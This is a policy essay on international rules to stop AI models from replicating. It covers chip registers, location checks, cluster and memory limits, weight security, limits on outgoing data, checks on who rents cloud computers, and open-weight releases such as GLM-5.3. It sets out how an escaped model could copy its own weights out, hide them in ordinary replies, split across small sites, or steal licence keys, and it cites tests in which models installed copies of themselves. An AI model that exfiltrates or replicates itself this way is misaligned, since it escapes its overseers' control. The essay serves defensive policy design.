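A chip register would work much like a register of cars. The manufacturer would record each chip's serial number and first buyer, later owners would report when they sell, move or scrap it, and the government would keep the list. Under an agreement, states could exchange their totals and let inspectors check a sample of entries against the chips in a building. If a copy were spreading, officials could look up who owns a machine and which other machines could hold the same AI model.

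Keeping records of chips is cheap. The closest American proposal, the Chip Security Act, is an anti-smuggling bill that would allow the Commerce Department to keep a record of exported chips, their locations and their users. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the whole bill would cost the government $12 million through 2031, mostly for the equivalent of ten extra staff. Companies would have to supply information on request, but the budget office expects them to have it already.

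Chips become harder to track after the first sale. Nvidia's chips usually reach a data centre inside another company's computers, often through several intermediaries. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the US Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026 that smuggled chips come from "our customers' customers' customer" (The Korea Times, *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing*, 2026). A seller who wants to hide a chip can report it as broken, or sell the shell company that owns it, which leaves the register unchanged.

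A new register would also leave out the chips that people already own, and a few dozen of those are enough for replication. Their share of the world's capacity would shrink quickly. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in November 2026 that the world's capacity to run AI agents, counting all chips sold to date, had grown by a factor of 4.6 in the year to mid-2026. Chips from before mid-2025 therefore provided only about 22 percent of capacity a year later, and a register of new sales begun in mid-2025 would have covered the rest. But MIRI's draft argues that the danger depends on how many unmonitored chips exist, not on their share of the total, and for replication that is clearly right. MIRI would have police and intelligence agencies look for old chips through sales records, mandatory reporting, electricity use and whistleblowers, which would cost far more than running the register.

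### Export controls and smuggling

Export controls are the only one of these measures that governments already use on a large scale. An American company needs a licence from the Commerce Department to send advanced chips to certain countries, and the department can refuse or attach conditions. The controls reduce sales and give the buyer's country a stronger reason to make its own chips. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group, describes the department as facing a dilemma between broad restrictions, which raise demand for Chinese chips, and generous approvals, which make diversion easier.

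Smugglers get chips past these controls. At the December hearing, Huang acknowledged that computers with Nvidia chips had reached China illegally, but insisted that Nvidia had followed the law and never knowingly diverted its technology. His admission is good evidence of smuggling because it goes against the company's interest, but it does not establish how much occurs. Federal prosecutors gave some idea of the scale in March 2026, when they charged three people with illegally moving $2.5 billion worth of American servers and AI technology to China, according to Sputnik's *美媒：美国多家网络安全公司支持一项旨在防止人工智能芯片走私到中国和其他国家的法案* (2026). Sputnik is a Russian state outlet, and the charges remain allegations.

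The case of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips, shows how hard it is to check a shipment. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that buyers often leave the computers in boxes for weeks or months before installing them. When Nvidia tried to inspect Megaspeed's shipments, "we got the impression they didn't want us to look at all the boxes", and Nvidia's top lawyer stopped further sales. Nvidia has found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled anything, and the Justice Department is still investigating. If a supplier that can cut off sales cannot get all the boxes opened, a foreign inspector will need a clear legal right to open them.

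A customer can also use chips remotely instead of smuggling them. In *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026), the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, cites reports that Chinese developers use American chips remotely in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) describes the same worry among other lawmakers. Remote use is the more important gap for replication, because an escaped model doesn't need to move a chip across a border if it can rent or break into one. Only the company that rents out the chips can check who the customer is.

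Export controls are also a poor foundation for an agreement between the United States and China, because their present purpose is to keep the best chips from China. They also don't prohibit a copy from running inside the United States. In MIRI's draft, both countries would instead apply export controls mainly to states outside the agreement. This seems a better use, because it would prevent those states from becoming refuges for unmonitored chips and give them a reason to join.

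### Checking where a chip is

A location check can reveal whether a chip has left the place its owner declared. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back. The server times the exchange. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the exchange takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most about 1,000 kilometres away. A chip moved from Singapore to Shenzhen, some 2,600 kilometres away, would take at least about 26 milliseconds to answer a server in Singapore.

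An owner can delay a chip's reply to the server, but this only makes the chip appear farther away. To make it appear closer, the owner would have to extract its secret key and put it in another device near the server, which is difficult if the manufacturer has protected the key well. It is much easier to keep the chip from replying. A chip stored in a box cannot reply, and MIRI's draft warns that owners could decline to install the necessary software updates. The rule therefore has to set a deadline for replying and treat a missed deadline as a violation, even though some chips will miss it only because they are broken or waiting to be installed.

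The American chip industry has given conflicting accounts of whether chip tracking is practical. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Bill Foster, a congressman who supports the Chip Security Act, says Nvidia's representatives told him "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). They never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when asked to confirm it. Foster's account is believable, though, because Nvidia already sells a similar tool, which it announced in December 2025. Customers can use it to monitor their chips across data centres, and its data could indicate which country a chip is in, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor*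 (2026).

Nobody has published a reliable estimate of what the checks would cost chipmakers. The budget office did not estimate the cost, because it does not count export licence conditions as a new burden on companies.

Congress has been loosening its proposed location-verification requirement. The *Chip Security Act 2025* (U.S. Congress, 2025) would have required location verification for every advanced chip before export, starting within 180 days of enactment. In March 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised bill by 42 votes to 0, according to *UNANIMOUS*, a press release from the bill's sponsor, Huizenga. The revision extended the deadline to a year and let the Commerce Department accept on-site audits, or regular assurances from a trusted company, in place of location signals.

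In June 2026, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026) proposed adding a less strict version of the committee's bill to the annual defence bill. The department would first study the options and report within 210 days. It could then decide whether its rule would require companies to report failed checks, which the committee's bill made mandatory. The department could also waive the requirements if, among other conditions, they unduly burdened American competitiveness.

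Congress had passed none of these measures by early December. Newsroom America reports that senators may add three chip-security bills to the defence bill, which nearly always becomes law. Scott backed such measures for the first time on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), so some version now has a good chance of becoming law.

The version of the bill that passes may be weak. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that the bill calls for "periodic" audits but does not require them to be random or at short notice, so an owner could move chips before the inspectors arrive. Rehman also calculates that stronger mechanisms might not become compulsory until about four years after enactment. Rehman claims no legal expertise, but the bill's text supports both points, and the unopened boxes at Megaspeed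 make the first a practical concern. Rehman would also make the record of exported chips compulsory, because inspectors under a future treaty could use it. For a treaty, though, the record would be far from complete, since Huizenga's amendment leaves out every chip inside the United States.

Even a perfect location check would not detect a copy, because a chip in an approved data centre passes the check whatever it is running. Once someone has found the copy by other means, officials could use the check to find out which country the chip is in and which government can order its owner to switch it off.

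### Limiting and monitoring large clusters

Governments could also limit how many chips an owner may connect, or require monitoring of what large clusters do. Two draft treaties take this approach. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposed a worldwide ceiling on the computing power used to build a model. MIRI's November 2025 draft has a similar ceiling and adds a limit on clusters of chips.

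| Provision | Miotti | MIRI |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on training | Above 10^24 FLOP | Above 10^24 FLOP |
| Controls on smaller training runs | Safeguards above 10^21 FLOP | Approval and monitoring above 10^22 FLOP |
| Running models above the ceiling | Forbidden, as are possession and transfer | Existing models may continue |
| Chips | States report large concentrations | More than 16 H100-equivalents only in monitored facilities |

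Both ceilings are about a hundred times lower than the largest training runs of 2025. MIRI chose a low figure because too high a ceiling could be disastrous.

Miotti's treaty comes closer to a rule on replication, because it bans running or possessing a model above the ceiling, as well as training one. An escaped copy of such a model would be illegal wherever it ran, but so would many ordinary copies. MIRI's researchers list two open-weight models above the ceiling, DeepSeek-R1 at about 4 × 10^24 FLOP and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B at about 5 × 10^24, and anyone who had downloaded either would be breaking the treaty the day it took effect. Miotti's definitions also need fixing, because they count only 32-bit operations. Developers now do most training with 16-bit or 8-bit numbers, so a company could argue that hardly any of its arithmetic counts.

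MIRI's cluster limit looks strict, since 16 H100s fit in two ordinary servers. Whether it would catch a running copy depends on memory. Take a model with one trillion parameters and store each in 8 bits, or one byte. The weights fill 1,000 gigabytes. At 80 gigabytes per H100, 1,000 ÷ 80 = 12.5, so 13 chips can hold them. Storing the parameters more or less precisely changes the number of chips:

| Bits per parameter | Size of the weights | H100s needed | Above MIRI's limit? |
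|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2,000 GB | 25 | Yes |
| 8 | 1,000 GB | 13 | No |
| 4 | 500 GB | 7 | No |

Thirteen chips leave only 40 gigabytes for the text the model is working on, so an operator would probably use all 16. The draft allows this because the limit applies only above 16. MIRI's researchers put the price of 16 H100s at about $500,000 in 2025. Renting them would cost $40 to $64 an hour at the prices in the replication tests of May 2026.

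The ceiling on training does not restrict the copy either, because it counts only the operations used to train a model. Sixteen H100s at full speed perform about 1.6 × 10^16 operations a second and would need nearly two years to reach 10^24. The cluster limit is therefore a sensible barrier to secret training, but a copy is already trained and can start work as soon as its weights are in memory.

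A copy inside a monitored data centre might also go unnoticed. Under MIRI's draft, inspectors first determine whether the chips are training a new model or running an existing one, and running an existing one is permitted. An unauthorised copy would look like permitted work unless the inspectors also asked who had started it. MIRI's researchers acknowledge that their framework focuses on training and that controls on running existing models would have to be more invasive.

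Counting in H100-equivalents creates another gap, because the unit measures arithmetic speed and a copy also needs memory. Nvidia's H20 chip, designed for the Chinese market under American export controls, has roughly 15 percent of an H100's speed but 96 gigabytes of memory. If inspectors convert by speed alone, 106 H20s count as slightly fewer than 16 H100s. Those H20s together have just over 10 terabytes of memory, enough for a frontier model with 5 trillion parameters. An unmonitored cluster could therefore run a copy of one of the strongest models in the world, though slowly.

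A drafter can fix this by adding a limit on total memory. A limit of 500 gigabytes would cover even the 4-bit version of the trillion-parameter model. It would also cover any server with eight H100s, which has 640 gigabytes. Many universities and ordinary companies own such servers, and nobody could station inspectors at all of them. It would be more realistic to require owners to register machines above 500 gigabytes and to permanently monitor only much larger sites.

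Owners can also evade a cluster limit by dividing their chips among many small sites. This makes training much slower, because the chips have to exchange results constantly, but it hardly affects replication, since separate copies can work independently. A hundred sites with 16 chips each could run a hundred copies of the trillion-parameter model without any site exceeding the limit.

Monitoring large sites has other drawbacks. MIRI's researchers expect that inspectors will at first need continuing physical access to the chips, and they acknowledge that this could leak sensitive information and impose costs on industry and financial markets. A government that wants only to prevent replication may consider these drawbacks serious, particularly when the smallest dangerous clusters remain unmonitored.

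### Chips that need a licence to keep running

A manufacturer could build chips that slow down or stop unless they regularly receive a new permit. The permit is a short message signed with a secret key, and the chip checks the signature before continuing. If officials learn that an escaped model is running on certain chips, they can stop those chips without the owner's cooperation by refusing to renew the permits. No other measure on this list can do that when the owner is a criminal or a hostile government.

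With weekly permits, a copy could run for up to seven days after the decision to stop it, and for three and a half days on average. Hourly permits would stop it sooner, but a fault at the licensing office could then shut down hospitals and banks within the hour.

Whoever controls the permits can also switch off another country's computers. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the H20, and Nvidia replied publicly that its chips had no kill switches or back doors. American lawmakers are wary too. Huizenga's amendment specifies that it does not direct the Commerce Department to require a kill switch or a mechanism that stops chips working outside a permitted area. It also does not direct the department to require physical changes to chips for location checks.

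An agreement could reduce this fear by letting two governments issue permits and programming the chips to accept a permit from either one. Neither government could then stop the other's chips alone, but together they could stop an escaped model by refusing to issue permits. But either government could also keep a copy running on its territory by continuing to issue them. That may be tolerable for a runaway model that no government wants, but it is much less tolerable for a military worm.

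Permits also cannot control older chips made without the function, and a skilled owner might remove it from newer ones. The signing key would become a valuable target for theft, including by a capable escaped model, which could use it to license its own machines. MIRI's draft proposes developing tamper-resistant mechanisms on chips, but warns that owners could probably get around them if inspectors did not know where the chips were. Licensing therefore works only with registration and location checks, and chips with the function would take years to make up most of the supply.

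### Models that need no data centre

All of these controls can miss small models, like the one on Anthropic's television boxes, because such models don't need the chips in question. Huizenga's amendment excludes chips that their makers did not design or market for data centres, and the other proposals have similar exclusions. A worm that spreads through household devices would never use a registered chip.

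Supporters of chip controls can reply that the controls still limit the strongest copies. At MIRI's price of about $31,000 per H100, a $2.5 billion diversion, the scale American prosecutors alleged in March, would amount to about 80,000 chips. Those chips could hold 80,000 copies of a model with 27 billion parameters, about 6,000 copies of the trillion-parameter model at 8 bits, or at most 640 copies of a model with 5 trillion parameters at 16 bits. Every chip that officials recover removes more small copies than large ones, but only the small copies have millions of other machines to run on.

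That reply is sound but incomplete, and it matters because a stronger model is probably better at finding new weaknesses, earning money and avoiding detection. Chip controls also make it harder for an escaped system to train a better successor. Sixteen H100s would need about 200 years to perform the 10^26 operations of a large 2025 training run, and household devices are even less suitable for training because the connections between them are slow. But 640 copies of a frontier model could still do a great deal of harm, so the controls reduce the danger but don't make it small.

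The protection also weakens over time. MIRI's researchers cite an estimate that the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability falls to a third each year. To keep the same level of control over training, their cluster limit would have to fall from 16 chips to about five after one year, and to less than one after three. They therefore want to restrict AI research, because they think ordinary computers would otherwise eventually become dangerous. A government that accepts a ban on uncontrolled replication may well refuse this much larger demand.

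The number of agents that a given share of the world's chips can run is rising quickly. Smugglers who kept the same share of total capacity hidden could have run 4.6 times as many agents in mid-2026 as a year earlier. Epoch AI attributes much of this increase to newer chips. The computing power of chips sold grew more slowly, at about 2.5 times a year. Epoch expects the growth in agents to slow, but any limit based on today's chips will need regular revision.

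Extending the controls to household computers would not solve the problem. MIRI's researchers doubt that anyone could monitor all of these computers and consider it morally undesirable to try. For models small enough to run on them, an agreement has to govern developers' decisions about publishing the weights or rely on better device security.

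## Controlling access to model weights and rented computers

A copy of an AI system can run on a rented or hijacked computer as long as it has the weights. An agreement can therefore put duties on the developers who store weights and on the companies that rent out computers. But a duty to guard weights does little to prevent copying once the developer has published them, and the best downloadable models are now only months behind the closed ones.

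### Guarding the weights

The usual measure of how well a developer protects its model weights is a scale of five security levels, SL1 to SL5. It comes from *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues for RAND, a US research organisation. Each level corresponds to the strongest attacker that the developer can keep out. At SL1 this is an amateur, and at SL2 a professional hacker looking for easy targets. SL3 adds organised criminals and disloyal staff, according to *Security*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI. At SL4 the developer can withstand routine operations by the most capable states, and at SL5 even their top-priority ones. The report identifies 38 distinct ways of attacking the weights, according to a summary, also titled *Securing AI Model Weights*, by Irregular, the security firm whose chief executive co-wrote the report.

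A treaty could refer to these levels instead of listing particular locks and firewalls, which would soon be out of date. The top level, SL5, is still years away. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) turns it into 43 requirements with a target of 2028 or 2029, starting with the buildings, hardware and staff that a company has to plan long in advance. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo calls for a US national effort to reach it. Negotiators could probably require SL3 soon after signing and set a later date for SL5.

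The attackers that SL5 is meant to stop are mostly the intelligence services of the states that would sign the agreement. Each government already wants to keep its rivals away from its best models, so it has a selfish reason to comply, which is rare in arms control. The same rivalry makes compliance hard to verify, because no government will show Chinese or American inspectors exactly how it keeps those countries' spies out.

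RAND's levels are also about human thieves. *Securing AI from exfiltration*, by multipliercg, lists a model that copies itself out as a separate threat. The two differ in practice because a thief has to get into the data centre first, while the model is already running there and may have valid passwords if the company uses it as an engineer. Drafters most need controls that work no matter who or what is sending the file.

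### Limits on outgoing data

Because model weights are large files, a developer can slow their theft by capping the rate at which data leaves the machines that hold them. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) points out that if only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than 10 gigabytes, whatever the method of attack. Anthropic already uses such a limit, according to *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025).

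The time needed to steal a model's weights is the file size divided by the connection speed. Copying a trillion-parameter model of 1,000 gigabytes takes 100 seconds at 10 gigabytes a second, which leaves little time to respond to an alert. At 1 megabyte a second, it takes about 11.6 days.

| Model | Size of the file | At 10 GB a second | At 1 MB a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 trillion parameters, 16 bits | 10,000 GB | 17 minutes | 116 days |
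| 1 trillion parameters, 8 bits | 1,000 GB | 100 seconds | 11.6 days |
| 1 trillion parameters, 4 bits | 500 GB | 50 seconds | 5.8 days |
| 27 billion parameters, 4 bits | 13.5 GB | 1.4 seconds | 3.75 hours |

A cap protects large models much better than small ones, but it protects large models less well than the table suggests, because a thief can compress the file. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) examines this problem. Somebody who runs a model every day wants a format that chips can use directly, but a thief only has to unpack the file once and may accept some loss of quality. If compression shrank the 1,000 gigabytes to a tenth, copying the file out at 1 megabyte a second would take 28 hours.

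Legitimate traffic also reduces the margin, because the company has to send the model's output to customers. Suppose a site produces a million tokens a second, at about 4 bytes of text per token. The cap then has to be at least 4 megabytes a second. If customers use half of that on average, a thief who uses the other half can move 1,000 gigabytes in under six days.

Compression helps the defender, because text compresses better than weights do. If the company compresses its outgoing text to a fifth of its size and lowers the cap in proportion, the same theft takes 29 days. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* proposes that the most capable model never write to customers directly. It would answer a limited number of short questions from a weaker model, which would then write the full reply. This would be very secure but would make the product worse, so a company would want its competitors bound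 by the same rule before trying it.

A clever thief would hide the weights inside ordinary replies, for instance through small choices of wording that encode the file. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* suggests checking outgoing replies against what the model should have produced. It also recommends that no message leave the server unless it answers a request. This stops a model from sending data unprompted, but an outside accomplice could still send the requests, which is one reason the paper also recommends identity checks on customers.

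Even an imperfect cap on outgoing data slows a leak a great deal. A model that sent only 10 kilobytes a second to avoid detection would need more than three years to send 1,000 gigabytes, and by then better models would be available for free. But the cap doesn't stop a person from carrying the weights out on a disk, and 1,000 gigabytes fit on one smaller than a matchbox. It doesn't protect know-how either. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) notes that a short conversation can be enough to pass on some of the techniques behind a model. This matters less for replication, since anyone who learned the techniques would still need an expensive training run to produce a copy.

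*Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* also studies forensic watermarks, marks hidden in the weights. An investigator who found a copy of a model on a hospital's server could use the watermark to identify the model's owner, and the hospital could then sue that owner. Watermarks would not prevent the theft itself.

### Approval by several people

Companies sometimes have good reason to move weights, for example to open a new data centre. They will not wait twelve days for each transfer, so they need a faster channel, and anyone who controls that channel can get around the cap.

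The standard safeguard is to require several people to approve any transfer of the weights. The company encrypts the weights and splits the key among, say, five employees, so that unlocking the file takes at least three of them. If each approver independently has a 1 percent chance of being bribed or fooled, requiring two approvals lowers the risk to 1 in 10,000. Anthropic announced in May 2025 that it required two people to authorise access to the weights of its most capable models.

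The chances are not really independent. An attacker who controls the software that displays the request can deceive all the approvers at once, and colleagues who trust each other tend to approve what the other has approved. An AI agent working on the company's systems might also be able to operate an approver's account. A treaty should therefore specify that the approvers are people, that they approve on separate devices no agent can operate, and that they see where the file is going.

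An inspector could check much of this without seeing the weights. The company would keep a log of approved transfers, and a meter on the outgoing cables would record how much data left. If the meter showed 1,000 gigabytes more than the log and customer traffic could explain, the company would have to account for the difference. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* relies on a similar combination to monitor every copy of a model in use. Strong security keeps the weights inside one data centre, so inspectors only have to watch that data centre closely.

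### Knowing who rents a computer

If the weights get out, the copy still needs a computer to run on, and renting one is easy. A server with eight H100 GPUs, enough to run the trillion-parameter model at 4-bit precision, cost about $20 to $32 an hour in May 2026.

Know-your-customer rules, which come from banking, require a company that rents out computers to find out who its customers are and, in some versions, what they run. The company would check a customer's identity before opening an account and ask more questions about orders above a certain size. It would keep records, report suspicious orders, and cut off a customer if it learned that an unauthorised system was running.

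Identity checks were among the tasks that models found hard in the UK's 2025 tests. That may not last, since forged documents and faked video calls keep improving. A system could also pay a person to open an account, or take over the account of a real customer whose documents are valid. The company therefore has to monitor how accounts are used after they open, as credit card companies have done for decades. If a shop that has rented one small web server for three years suddenly orders eight H100s in another country, the company should telephone the shop.

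Whether such a rule helps prevent replication depends largely on the reporting threshold. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify their foreign customers and report those who train very large AI models. The presidential order behind the proposal had set a provisional threshold of 10^26 FLOP. Like the training ceilings in the draft treaties, that threshold would miss a copy of an AI system, because running a copy doesn't involve training.

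Researchers who study verification have also focused mostly on large-scale computing. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* covers the use of thousands of chips for several months and deliberately excludes smaller activities. Running a thousand chips for three months takes more than two million chip-hours, compared with about 11,500 for sixteen chips running for a month.

To control replication, it would make more sense to set the threshold by memory, as with the registration of machines above 500 gigabytes. Any customer who rents a full server would then exceed it. Most of these customers would be universities and ordinary businesses, so the checks would have to be quick, perhaps an identity document, a traceable payment and a sentence on what the machine is for. A customer could also stay below the threshold by renting one chip from each of seven companies and running a copy of the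 AI system across them over the internet, though it would run slowly. Banks have the same problem with people who split up deposits, and they deal with it partly by reporting to a central office that can add the deposits together. A similar office for computer rentals would learn a great deal about who is working on what, and many companies would object with good reason.

Some gaps would remain even with a good threshold:

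- A large cloud company may sell capacity in bulk to a reseller and see one customer where there are really hundreds. The 2024 proposal dealt with this sensibly by making American companies responsible for the identity checks of their foreign resellers.
- Small providers have no compliance department, and some online marketplaces let people rent out a few graphics cards at home. If a treaty exempts them, that is where a copy will go. The marketplace handles the payments, so it could do the checking on behalf of the owners.
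- A provider in a state outside the agreement has no duty at all. Members could forbid their own companies to resell capacity there and use export controls to keep new chips away, but neither step would reach the chips that such a state already has.

The duty to cut off a customer also needs careful wording, because a company that fears fines will cut off too many customers. Freezing a customer's new orders on suspicion does little damage, but shutting down everything a hospital runs on rented computers could kill someone, so it should require stronger evidence or an order from an official.

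Governments have made several attempts at such rules, mostly with other aims in mind:

| Rule | Duty on the company renting out computers | Status |
|---|---|---|
| US Commerce Department proposal | Verify foreign customers and report very large training runs | Proposed January 2024; still unfinished when President Trump revoked the order behind the reporting duty in January 2025 |
| California's SB 1047 | Identify customers with very large orders and be able to shut down the models they train or run | Vetoed by the governor, September 2024 |
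| US Commerce Department guidance | Look out for foreign customers who may be training models for military or weapons programmes | Published May 2025 |
| Remote Access Security Act | Follow export control law when renting restricted chips to foreign customers | Passed by the US House, January 2026 |
| China's Cybersecurity Law | Register users of many network services under their real names | In force since 2017 |

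The US federal measures, including the Commerce Department's move in November against Chinese rentals overseas, apply mainly to foreigners, so a runaway model using a US resident's account would not trigger most of them. The California bill failed, but it is the best starting point for a drafter because it covered models that customers run as well as models they train.

### GLM-5.3 and releases that nobody can recall

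Security levels and outgoing limits no longer matter for a model once its developer has published the weights. A recent example is Z.ai's GLM-5.3, announced on 14 August 2026. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai held back the weights for two weeks, warning that the model was very good at finding and exploiting security flaws. In the meantime, selected security partners could use it in controlled environments. *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) reports that a researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing safety consultancy, knew of no earlier case in which a Chinese laboratory had publicly given safety as its reason for delaying a release. The weights have been on Hugging Face since 28 August.

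Z.ai had added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained it to refuse malicious tasks. Screening and monitoring work only on a company's own servers. Anyone who downloads the weights gets only the trained refusals, and can train those away. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* describes the licence as the very permissive MIT licence, while Cornelißen (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, writes that it is not the MIT licence. The difference hardly matters here, because people who release worms would ignore the licence terms.

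The hardware is more of a barrier. GLM-5.3 has 320 billion parameters and, according to Cornelißen, needs at least 217 gigabytes of memory. That is too much for a television box, but three H100s or a few very expensive desktop computers can hold it. Anyone who wants to run many copies of a model this size will probably have to rent computers, so know-your-customer rules remain useful for large models even when they are public.

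Opinions about the danger depend partly on who is assessing it. Anthropic's assessment, by Fasano and colleagues, is the most alarming. They report that the simple tricks that got past GLM-5.3's safeguards failed against Claude models with theirs on. This comparison helps Anthropic commercially, since it is a competitor that sells only closed models. But others agree about the model's abilities. Twelve days earlier, an assessment by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) called it the most cyber-capable open-weight model. CAISI has no product to sell, although it belongs to a government that wants American AI to stay ahead of China's. Irregular found that GLM-5.3 could complete 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, a record for an openly available model but behind the leading models, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled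 tests, researchers say* (2026).

Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, reports that the model built working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release. Blanco also cites the researcher Nathan Lambert, who pointed out on 6 October that nobody had publicly linked a serious attack to GLM-5.3 in more than a month. Lambert thinks this weakens the case for banning open models. It counts against predictions of immediate disaster, but five or six weeks is a short time, and victims seldom find out which model an attacker used.

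The older GLM-5.2 may be more relevant to replication, even leaving aside its role in Anthropic's worm experiment. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rated its cyber abilities as similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, the model that installed working copies in 81 percent of Palisade's runs. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in February 2026, and Z.ai published GLM-5.2 in June. Hacking and replication are different skills, so GLM-5.2 would not necessarily score 81 percent. But the dates suggest that a public model of similar strength can appear soon after a closed model with a worrying score. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that leading open-weight models trail the frontier on cyber tasks by 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

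### Testing before release, and the case for openness

The argument for testing first is simply that publication is irreversible, so a mistake lasts as long as anyone keeps the file.

Supporters of open models have several good replies. *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk as Open-Model Fight Escalates* (2026) explains that researchers and businesses can run such models on their own machines and retrain them, usually for less money. Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute thinks the clearest argument for openness is that it keeps power from concentrating in a few hands. Independent safety researchers also depend on open weights because most cannot look inside a closed model.

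Open weights also give users independence from American companies and the government that regulates them. In June 2026 the US government issued an order against Anthropic that SecureWorld's *Alert* describes as a blanket suspension and the most aggressive intervention to date. A bank in Nairobi that builds its services on an American company's model has to plan for such orders, but nobody else can switch off a model that the bank runs on its own servers. This attracts the bank to open weights and also worries people drafting rules on replication.

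Restricting only American developers would achieve little. At least seven Chinese developers publish the weights of highly capable models, according to *Red Lines* (2026), a US think tank's report on Chinese AI. SecureWorld also relays the argument that limiting American models without a plan for foreign ones leaves the distribution of open models to China. The weakness of unilateral limits makes an international rule more valuable, provided that China joins.

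There are some signs that China might restrict open models. In July, analysts quoted by the South China Morning Post thought China might soon tighten its rules on them, according to Shen's *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models* (2026). In October, two Chinese ministries proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies with uses in cyberattacks, including advance registration for some exports, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026). If the ministries treat putting weights on a public website as an export, companies like Z.ai might have to register before their next release. But the final list is not out, and China still has an interest in spreading its open models.

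Testing across borders before a model's weights are published has happened once, on a small scale. In July, UK AISI and CAISI (2026) jointly evaluated the cyber abilities of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Moonshot had released the model on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. Those eleven days were enough for a preliminary look but not for the harder stage of a replication test, and the two institutes had no power to stop the weights from being published.

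A workable rule would be narrower than a ban on open weights. It would require the developer of any model above a modest level of ability to submit it for a replication test before publishing the weights. If the model passed, no party could block its publication on replication grounds. If it failed, the developer could still sell access to it or share it with vetted researchers. The testers would need a deadline of perhaps sixty days, because indefinite delay can amount to a ban. They also could not all be American, because then the rule would not help the bank in Nairobi.

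Z.ai's staged release makes more sense as a defense against hacking than against replication. Two weeks give software companies time to repair some of the flaws that a model can find, and Anthropic's partners used early access to Claude Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 such flaws. No comparable repair exists for a model's ability to install itself on a computer, because installing software is a legitimate use of a computer. The danger of replication is therefore about as large after the two weeks as before.

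### Models that are already public

A treaty cannot make people delete model weights from millions of disks, and trying would turn ordinary researchers into offenders. In July, Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, published an argument that keeping dangerous models from bad actors is "an unwinnable battle" and that governments should focus on cybersecurity instead. This is mostly right for models already released, because better passwords on household devices and faster security fixes on servers work against every worm, whichever model it runs.

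Governments could still run replication tests on the strongest public models and publish the results, so that cloud companies and security firms know which ones to worry about. Hosting sites could stop offering models that prove able to replicate, which would at least hamper a worm that has to download its weights. Cloud companies could recognise an unaltered copy of such a model by its digital fingerprint and question the customer, although changing a single number in the file changes the fingerprint.

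The treaty also needs a rule for altered versions of public models. People constantly retrain these models and post the results, and one of those versions could be much better at spreading than the original. The simplest solution is to leave existing files alone and treat every altered version as a new release. If the original failed its test, anyone posting an altered version would have to get that version tested too. Large companies and well-known sites would probably comply, but anonymous uploaders would not.

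## Checking declared and hidden uses of computing power

Suppose a state has accepted rules on chips, weights and rented computers. Other governments will want evidence that its companies follow them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, divides the checking into four questions:

1. Is the declared work what the company says it is? A company might report that its chips were serving customers when they were training a new model.
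2. Does the declared work pass the agreed tests? An honest company might openly run a model that nobody has tested for replication.
3. Is all use of the known data centres accounted for? Some chips in a declared building might be doing work that appears in no report.
4. Are there data centres that nobody has declared?

A state that intends to cheat will exploit whichever question inspectors are worst at answering. If inspectors can answer the first three questions almost perfectly but have only a one in ten chance of finding a hidden data centre, a careful state will use a hidden data centre and escape detection nine times out of ten.

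Baker and colleagues describe six "layers" of checking, each of which could in principle answer all four questions by itself. Three are technical: security features inside chips, devices that read the traffic between machines, and sensors such as power meters. The other three rely on people: whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence. They designed the layers for large-scale computing, so the same methods may be less suited to finding an unauthorised copy of a model.

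### Security features inside the chips

Many processors have a feature called secure boot, which lets them start only if their basic software carries an approved digital signature. An agreement could use this feature to make every AI chip run software that keeps a signed log of which model the chip ran, on what data and with what result. The log would give inspectors a more direct view of what a chip has done than any other layer of verification.

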